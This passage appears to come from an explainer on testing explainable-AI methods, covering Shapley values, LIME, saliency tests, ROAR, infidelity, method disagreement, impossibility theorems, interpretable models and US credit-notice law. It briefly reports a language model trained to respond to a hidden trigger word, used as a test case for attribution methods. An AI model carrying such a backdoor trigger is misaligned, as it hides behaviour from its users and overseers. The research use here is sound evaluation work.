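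Shapley values can be the same for two systems that follow different rules. Suppose one landlord's software approves applicants only if their income and rental history are both good (the strict rule), and another's approves them if either is good (the lenient rule). Consider an applicant with both, compared with a baseline applicant with neither, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Under the strict rule, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Under the lenient rule, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each input comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each input's Shapley value is 0.5 under both rules.

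LIME's scores can differ between the two rules, depending on the weights it uses. If it gives full weight to the real application, half weight to each copy with one input made poor, and quarter weight to the copy with both made poor, each input scores 0.67 under the strict rule and 0.33 under the lenient one. If it weights all four equally, each input again scores 0.5 under both rules.

Saliency maps colour each pixel of an image by its contribution to the output. The simplest use the gradient, which is how fast the score for a category would change if the pixel changed slightly. A gradient can be close to zero even for an important pixel if the score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x₀, often a black one, to the real image x:

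IG = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα

S is the category's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's late layers. All of these methods need access to the network itself.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For the approved applicant, that change is making one input poor under the strict rule and two under the lenient rule, so the counterfactuals differ even though the Shapley values are the same. Counterfactuals can still mislead, because several changes may be equally small and, as Phillips and colleagues note, software often shows only one. An applicant told only that a poor income would have led to refusal might conclude that rental history did not matter.

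A tester can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered input to see whether the decision changes. It is harder to show that no smaller change would have worked.

### Agreement between an approximation and the model

Phillips and colleagues describe how to measure the fidelity of a simple model that explains a system, such as LIME's weighted sum or a decision tree that imitates the system. A tester can treat the system's output as the right answer and measure the simple model's accuracy against it with an ordinary accuracy measure.

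With a cut-off of 0.5, the two LIME sums in the tenant example reproduce all four possible decisions under each rule, a fidelity of 100%. This is partly due to the constant in each sum, which is −0.44 under the strict rule and +0.44 under the lenient one. If a letter printed the scores without the constant, the reader could not reproduce the decisions.

A simpler check is whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The Shapley values pass it under both rules, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up this way pass trivially.

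Both checks rely on the assumption that matching outputs imply matching reasons. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) object in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that explanations with similar fidelity can give inconsistent accounts of the same model. For example, the reason given in the refusal letters, a short rental history, predicted 90% of the decisions correctly, even though the decisions were based on evictions.

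### Deleting and inserting inputs

Testers can instead remove the inputs that an explanation picks out and see what happens to the output. Two common measures, which DeYoung and colleagues defined for words in a text, are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the chosen inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the chosen inputs alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning the output falls when the inputs it identifies as important are removed. It should also have low sufficiency, meaning the output barely falls when only those inputs are kept.

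Suppose the landlord's letter gives income as the only reason for approval. Under the strict rule, removing income reverses the decision, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score. But income alone is not enough for approval, so sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible score. Under the lenient rule, income is enough for approval but not necessary, so both measures are 0, which is the worst score for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency. These mixed results do not indicate a fault in either measure.

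Images have so many pixels that a single removal reveals little, so testers usually remove pixels in stages. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the standard pair of tests. In deletion, the tester blanks out the most important pixels first and plots the score as more of them disappear. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In insertion, the tester starts with a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

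*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. In the tenant example, both areas are 0.25 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the lenient rule, so the score is zero under both rules and hides the difference between them.

Results also depend on what replaces a deleted input. If the software replaces the applicant's income with the average income, and the average counts as good, deleting income changes nothing even under the strict rule. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods for images depends heavily on this choice. To address this, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* tests with two kinds of replacement. This reveals the problem but can't show which replacement is right.

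### Removing inputs and retraining

A model may fail on a photograph full of blank patches simply because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. An image classifier scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way scored 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

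Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing pixels at random.

On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy less than removing random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random selection. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared maps, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps.

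ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. ROAR also assesses a new network rather than the one that produced the explanations. If another input contains the same information as a removed one, the new network can use that instead, and accuracy may not fall until all the inputs containing that information are removed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, adds that retraining measures how informative a method's chosen inputs are on average, so it can't establish whether the explanation given to one person is right.

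Retraining does not distinguish between the two tenant rules either. Suppose half of applicants have a good income and half have a good rental history, independently. A model retrained without income would predict 75% of decisions correctly under both rules.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) reports that ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps, and that ROAD, a test that needs less computation because it avoids retraining, has the same bias. This bias may have affected the 2018 ranking, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two top-ranked methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

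*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes instead to prepare the model for missing inputs from the start. It defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of changing the inputs and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Preparing the model this way avoids retraining for each test, but it does not help a landlord who bought a finished model.

### Infidelity and stability

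Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also checks their size. The tester changes the input by various amounts I, uses the scores φ to predict how far the output should fall, and averages the squared error:

INFD = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

A lower infidelity means a more accurate explanation. For the approved applicant, suppose the tester removes income, rental history or both, each a third of the time. The Shapley values predict that the model's output will fall by 0.5, 0.5 and 1, respectively. It actually falls by 1, 1 and 1 under the strict rule and by 0, 0 and 1 under the lenient one. The infidelity is about 0.17 in both cases, because when only one feature is removed, the predicted fall is 0.5 too small under the strict rule and 0.5 too large under the lenient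 one.

No pair of scores could bring the infidelity to zero here. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.11, which requires scores of 0.67 each under the strict rule and 0.33 each under the lenient one. So the best explanation by this measure can differ between the two rules, although the Shapley values have the same infidelity under both.

Which explanation method scores best depends on the changes the tester makes to the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that Shapley values score best under one distribution of changes, removing one feature at a time scores best under another, and gradients score best when the changes are very small. A vendor could therefore choose changes that favor its own method, so a buyer should ask which changes the vendor used.

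Yeh and colleagues also define max-sensitivity, a measure of stability. It is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

SENS = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, for all y within r of x

Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. High sensitivity is a warning sign if the model's output has barely changed. But an explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity, whether or not it is true, and an accurate explanation sometimes has to change suddenly. If earning one dollar less would put an applicant below a strict income threshold, the reasons should change along with the decision. Yeh and colleagues therefore use sensitivity together with infidelity, which measures how poorly an explanation predicts changes in the model's output. They found that moderate smoothing of an explanation, by averaging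 it over nearby inputs, could improve both.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

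When the network's weights were randomized, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed the test. Maps from guided backpropagation and a hybrid method, Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without any training. A developer could not use such a map to find a fault in the network, because it would look much the same with or without the fault.

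In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network. The signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for a category from evidence against it, no longer matched those in the original map, but someone judging the maps by eye could have missed the change.

Later work qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the paper used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified responded to random weights.

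Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. A program that drew a new random map each time would pass easily. Shapley values would probably pass too, even though they don't distinguish the strict tenant rule from the lenient one. Of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, only those two give this applicant scores of 0.5 and 0.5, so almost any random replacement would change the scores.

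### Models with known reasons

The tests described so far have no correct explanation to compare with. Researchers can create one by building a model whose reasons they already know. In an early version of this test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words for any review, and found that LIME identified more than 90% of those words. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect, just as under the lenient rule.

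Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *XAI-Units*, a set of tests that each cover one kind of behaviour. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that the networks followed exact rules. Two of these rules are larger versions of the tenant rules, one requiring all of its inputs to be true and the other requiring at least one. The table gives the average squared error for four methods on these two rules and on a third network in which some inputs cancel others.

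| Method | All inputs needed | Any input enough | Inputs that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |
| Gradient × input | 0.094 | 3.287 | 0.175 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.470 |

No method was best throughout. The methods in the last two rows both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them probably comes from how the software approximates those values rather than from the theory. A company that reports using "SHAP" should therefore specify which version it ran and with what settings.

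The tests also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. Its version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an average error of 62.9 on one network. When Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT as its inventors had recommended, the error was zero.

In a language test, researchers trained a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared. On the version that responded most reliably, deleting words one at a time identified the trigger perfectly (a score of 1.0), while LIME scored 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04.

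Hand-built networks are much simpler than the models companies use, so other benchmarks train a model on artificial data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a dataset with 20 inputs, of which only five matter, and calculates the correct scores from the formula that generated the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds taken from *Where's Waldo?* books. Its models classify about 99% of the images correctly, and the paper presents this as evidence that the models rely on the shapes.

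That inference can fail because a model may learn a different rule from the one used to generate the data. When Lee and colleagues made certain shapes appear more often on certain backgrounds, networks learned to use the background. A benchmark that still treated the shape as the right answer would penalise an explanation that correctly identified the background.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by measuring what the trained model actually does. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made of separate parts. A part's true importance is the change in output when the researchers remove it:

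gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not new to the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes, time series and tables of data, and found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested. The test derives the correct explanation from the model's own behaviour, so it works even for a model that often misclassifies its inputs.

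But removing one part at a time is also just one way to define true importance. It would give income and rental history a true importance of 1 each under the strict rule and 0 each under the lenient one. An explanation that gave both inputs zero would then match the lenient rule's values exactly, although the applicant would be refused if both were removed. A benchmark that only checks whether the explanation names the inputs in the rule, as Ribeiro and colleagues' test did, would give the Shapley values a perfect score under both rules.

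### Identical scores, different advice

The difference matters most to someone the landlord turns down. If we compare an applicant who has a poor income and a poor rental history with one whose income and history are both good, the Shapley values are −0.5 for each factor under both rules. The landlord could truthfully write in a rejection letter that the two factors counted equally. But to be accepted, the applicant would need to improve only one factor under the lenient rule and both under the strict rule.

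To find out which advice is right, a tester can run the model on all four combinations and calculate the interaction between the inputs:

f(both good) − f(only income good) − f(only history good) + f(neither good)

This value is 1 under the strict rule and −1 under the lenient one. Here, a positive value means the inputs work only together, and a negative value means either can substitute for the other. Checking every combination of 20 inputs would be impractical, so the company would have to concentrate on changes applicants can realistically make.

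Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reach a similar conclusion about tests in general. They prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They trace these conflicts to the choice of which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that a tester should justify those choices by the purpose of the explanation. If a letter tells applicants what to change, the tester should test those changes, even if the explanation has a good deletion score.

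| Test | Access needed | What it can detect | Explanations it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | The model's outputs | An approximation that predicts different outputs | LIME, and trees or rules that imitate a model |
| Deletion and insertion | Outputs for altered inputs | Highly ranked inputs that have little effect | Feature scores, saliency maps and selected words |
| Retraining (ROAR) | Training data and the means to train many models | A method that ranks inputs no better than chance | Feature attribution methods, but not single explanations |
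| Infidelity | Outputs for altered inputs | Scores that predict the wrong size of change | Numerical feature scores |
| Stability | The explanation method and the model | Explanations that change when the output hardly does | Feature scores and saliency maps |
| Randomisation | The model's weights, or the data to retrain it | A method that ignores what the model learned | Mainly saliency maps |
| Known reasons | A purpose-built model and the explanation method | The kinds of rule on which a method fails | Any kind for which the benchmark has a right answer |
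| Running the counterfactual | Outputs for altered inputs | A stated change that does not alter the decision | Counterfactuals |

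## Why do tests of explanation accuracy fall short?

There is usually no independent record of why a real closed-box model produced an output. Researchers instead measure properties they think a good explanation should have, as *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) describes. According to Lee and colleagues, these measures usually give only a rough comparison of explanation methods. If one method scores 0.6 and another 0.4, the first may be better, but both could still be mostly wrong.

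Some tests also resemble the methods they assess. LIME alters inputs and records how the output changes, and many tests do much the same. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that a high score may then reflect the resemblance rather than accuracy. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on the deletion and insertion tests. The method may well produce good explanations, but its scores on those tests are weak evidence of that.

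Testing on models whose reasons are known avoids both problems, but the results may not carry over to real systems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to generate images by fixed rules, so that the researchers would know which pixels mattered. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to results with complex ones. A vendor's explanation tool could likewise pass a test on a small purpose-built network and still give false reasons for the decisions of the vendor's real software.

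### Same outputs, different reasons

Anyone who can run a model can compare an explanation with the model's outputs, but two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race carried weight in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, although race is correlated with inputs that it does use.

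Suppose risk scores fall steeply until age 25 and then level off. A linear model cannot follow that bend, so it gives the youngest people scores that are too low. If one racial group includes more of the youngest people, adding some weight to race partly corrects the error, so race wrongly appears to matter. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation. A summary can still be useful because it can show that scores differ between groups, whatever the cause.

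An explanation can be false even if it matches every decision a system makes. The false reason in the landlord's refusal letters matched 90% of the software's decisions. If evictions and short rental histories had always occurred together, it would have matched all of them. To tell the two reasons apart, a tester would then have to invent an applicant with an eviction and a long rental history, because no such person would appear in the data.

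### Reactions to damaged inputs

A model may respond to the strangeness of an invented case rather than to the information the tester changed. Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that this effect can be large for photographs. *Back to the Baseline* examines how it affects the deletion and insertion tests.

The insertion test ranked explanation methods more consistently than the deletion test across 11 kinds of replacement pixels and 14,000 explanations. But 80% of insertion's score came from images very unlike the network's training images, while 80% of deletion's score came from fairly natural ones.

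An ideal replacement would remove information and still leave a natural image, but none of the existing replacements the researchers tried did both. The network should also rate every category as equally likely when an image consists entirely of the replacement, but with most replacements it chose one category with high confidence. The researchers designed a new replacement for each network, which improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural. This method requires access to the network's internal layers, which an outside tester may not have.

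The choice of replacement matters even for the simplest models. *Back to the Baseline* proves that, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are among the best methods on the deletion test if the tester replaces inputs with zero. If the tester adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best.

Suppose a landlord scores applicants by adding their income points to three times their years of rental history, and one applicant has 6 income points and one year of history. Setting income to zero lowers the score by 6 points and setting history to zero lowers it by 3, so income seems more important. But changing income by one point moves the score by 1, and changing history by one year moves it by 3, so history seems more important. Both rankings are right, because income contributed more to this applicant's score, but another year of history would raise it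 more than another income point would.

### Explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often see such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They rarely compared the raw scores, which 24 considered incomparable between methods. Instead, they checked whether the methods named the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

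The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only the inputs that have the same position in both lists. If one explanation lists income, evictions and rental history, and another lists evictions, income and employment, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is zero.

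Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They also used rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk groups from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

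On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Agreement may therefore depend on how finely the methods divide the input as well as on the methods themselves.

To find out how people resolve conflicts between explanations, the researchers showed another 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. They cited a method's theory or how recently it was published in 33% of cases, a better fit with their intuition in 32%, and the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data in 23%.

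Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of these 14 people. Still, intuition is a poor way for an auditor to choose between explanations, because the auditor would tend to reject one showing that the model relied on something surprising, such as a postcode.

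*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. This could spare users some confusion, but it changes the model, so it does not help explain a model already in use. Disagreement also does not prove that any method is wrong. In the landlord example, plain gradients would rank history first and gradient × input would rank income first, and both rankings would be correct because the methods measure different things.

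### Testing the tests

A company might try to settle such a conflict by running a test of accuracy on each explanation, but the tests conflict too. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a way of checking this from psychology, where researchers ask whether different examiners give the same person similar marks. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks several explanation methods, and calculated how far the images agreed:

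α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. The researchers also checked whether different measures gave similar scores to the same saliency maps. They used one image classifier, four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the classifier.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the measures could be unreliable for individual maps, were sensitive to details such as how the tester altered pixels, and did not all measure the same property. A method that scores best on average over thousands of images may therefore not give the best explanation of the one image a doctor is looking at.

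A test of explanation accuracy must be reliable, but *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which applies two of the same checks, notes that a reliable test can still be invalid. A measure that always ranked the edge detector first would be perfectly reliable but would not measure how accurate the explanations are.

Later work has found more conflicts. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which explanation methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion, or the reverse. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that rankings by deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD usually differ. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong saliency map that outscored leading methods on existing measures. Fake-CAM's inventors proposed a new measure that gives it a poor score. Researchers often improve measures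 by fixing a known fault in the last one, but without the model's true reasons to compare against, they cannot tell how many faults remain.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes testing explanations without knowing the true reasons, by checking relations that accurate explanations should satisfy. It uses a group of models that are about equally accurate on the same data. Suppose the explanations name income as the top input for one model and rental history for another. Each model should respond more strongly to changes in its own top input than the other model does. A violation is a useful warning, but a true explanation can also fail these checks. Under the lenient tenant rule, for example, changing either good input alone doesn't affect the decision, even though both inputs support it.

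Shanklin and colleagues explain why better measurement may not end these conflicts. They analysed eight measures and sorted them into three groups by what each requires:

- The scores should predict how much the output changes.
- Disturbing the named inputs should change the output.
- Keeping the named inputs should preserve the output, or disturbing the others should leave it unchanged.

On this view, the measures can disagree without any of them being faulty because they measure different things, as height and weight do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. A company can do this and still choose a main measure that suits the explanation's purpose, if it names that measure before the test and publishes the other results too.

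### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some of the difficulty lies in the explanation methods rather than the tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many methods have a limit that better software cannot remove. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a set of baseline cases.
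- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the score it would have had on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case being explained, that the baseline includes values outside that range, and that the model could take many forms, including functions made of straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these assumptions, nobody can reliably predict from an input's score alone how the model would respond to a change in that input.

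For example, three models score applicants by income, and each model's scores follow straight lines between the points in the table. The applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $20,000.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| $35,000 | 57.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| $40,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| $45,000 | 62.5 | 50 | 62.5 |
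| Attribution to income | +10 | +10 | +30 |

A pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but income gets an attribution of +10 in both. Model A treats every income from $35,000 to $45,000 the same way model C does, but income gets a different attribution in each. Linearity extends the example to any model that adds up the separate effects of its inputs, however many there are.

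The theorem limits how accurately any rule can use the attributions to recognise models in which a higher income would help. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of recognising any such model, it must give a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some other models. Ignoring the attributions and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

This is a worst-case result, and the models that developers train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well explanations showed whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the right answers by running the networks on altered copies of each case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.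 Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not reliably.

On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. This test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, while people usually read saliency maps by region.

The theorem leaves some ways out. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a very small change, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, a tester can skip the attributions and run the model on altered inputs. With one input, the chance of detecting that it matters is at least:

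1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that the tester cares about, δ is the range over which the input varies, L is a limit on how fast the output can change, and n is the number of runs. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection and no false alarms. The researchers estimate that testing ten inputs that may matter only in combination takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection chance above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the test is practical only for narrow questions.

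Phillips and colleagues add that a developer can deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations, so an outside auditor cannot treat a reassuring explanation as proof that the model is fair.

### Rudin's case for simpler models

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using closed-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a separate explanation can never match the model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%. A self-interpretable model has no such gap, because its explanation is the calculation it uses.

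Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as age and income. One of her examples is a model that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
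3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A longer form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they have a 1% chance of entering each answer wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

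The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not test simple models against complex ones. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with machine learning, and people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison does suggest that a secret formula and a long questionnaire added no accuracy.

A 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO was a closer test. The organisers told entrants to build a closed-box model and explain it, but Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted defaults just as well. An interpretable model she helped build won a prize.

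Results from researchers with no stake in the argument would be more convincing. Krishna and colleagues provide some incidentally, because they had to train several models for their study of disagreement. Their accuracies on two tables of data were:

| Model | COMPAS risk group | German credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
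| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, tied for first on one dataset and came within a point of first on the other. The credit test used only 200 applicants, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance, and a team trying to maximize accuracy might have improved the complex models' scores. Still, a lender has no reason to assume from these results that it needs a complex model.

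Rudin also suggests that simple models might often be good enough, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Equally accurate models can also rely on different inputs, so the true reason an applicant was refused may depend on which model the lender happened to choose.

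Rudin's case is harder to make for data that isn't in tables, such as images and text. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision. She points to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or throat with typical examples of those parts, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But nobody has written a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does.

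Another objection is that interpretable models cost more to build, because finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem and developers need experts in the field to decide what would count as interpretable. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the extra work. Companies that sell predictions would also lose a trade secret by using such models, and she thinks only policy can overcome their resistance.

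Defenders of secret models argue that people would game a published one. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score has also become more creditworthy. This answer works better for lending than for fraud detection, where publishing the rules could help criminals avoid detection.

Rudin proposes that governments ban closed-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a closed-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even a sceptic could support that, since it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with an accuracy figure for the specific system.

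People can still make bad decisions with a readable model. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were worse at catching its large mistakes than people who could not.

### Judging accuracy for a stated question

A company that keeps its closed-box model can instead state exactly what its explanations mean. Shanklin and colleagues argue that nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy until its meaning is definite. "Refused because of an eviction" could mean that the software would have accepted the applicant without the eviction, that the eviction alone was enough for refusal, or that the eviction lowered the score more than anything else did.

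Suppose the letter makes the first claim. A tester can settle whether it is true by deleting the eviction record and running the software again. The tester doesn't need the missing record of the model's reasons. It also doesn't matter that a different model could have made the same decisions, because the claim is about what this one does. The tester can ignore explanation methods and measures that answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this test, because the tester isn't inferring the answer from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues also advise defining the task precisely first.

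Unnatural inputs remain a problem for some questions. Removing a mistaken eviction record leaves a realistic application, but giving a 19-year-old a 30-year rental history does not. An outside auditor also needs assurance that they are testing the software the company uses.

Choosing the question can also be difficult. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they reject. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons to list in a notice by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of inputs, and listing the groups with the largest shares. The purpose of the notice helps determine which profile to use. Applicants need to know where they fell short, so the best reference is someone near the approval threshold rather than an outstanding borrower.

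Knowing the purpose of the notice does not settle how to treat inputs that work together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each input, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either omitted problem would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

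Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix that notice but introduce errors in others. If there are two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the notice might omit both.

A developer may also want to know how a network calculated its output. Running the network on altered inputs may not reveal this, because different calculations can produce the same results.

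## Do explanation tools work on real lending decisions?

Consumer credit is a good test of explanation tools because US lenders already have to give accurate reasons when they refuse someone. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender owes the applicant specific reasons for any "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B implements the Act, and official interpretations fill in the details. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, summarises the main rules:

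- The lender must give the principal reasons. It can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.
- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- The lender must give the real reason even if its relevance is unclear to the applicant. The official example is "age of automobile".
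- The lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

In NIST's terms, the law requires explanation accuracy but only a little meaningfulness. Someone refused a loan because of "age of automobile" may not learn whether an older or a newer car would have helped.
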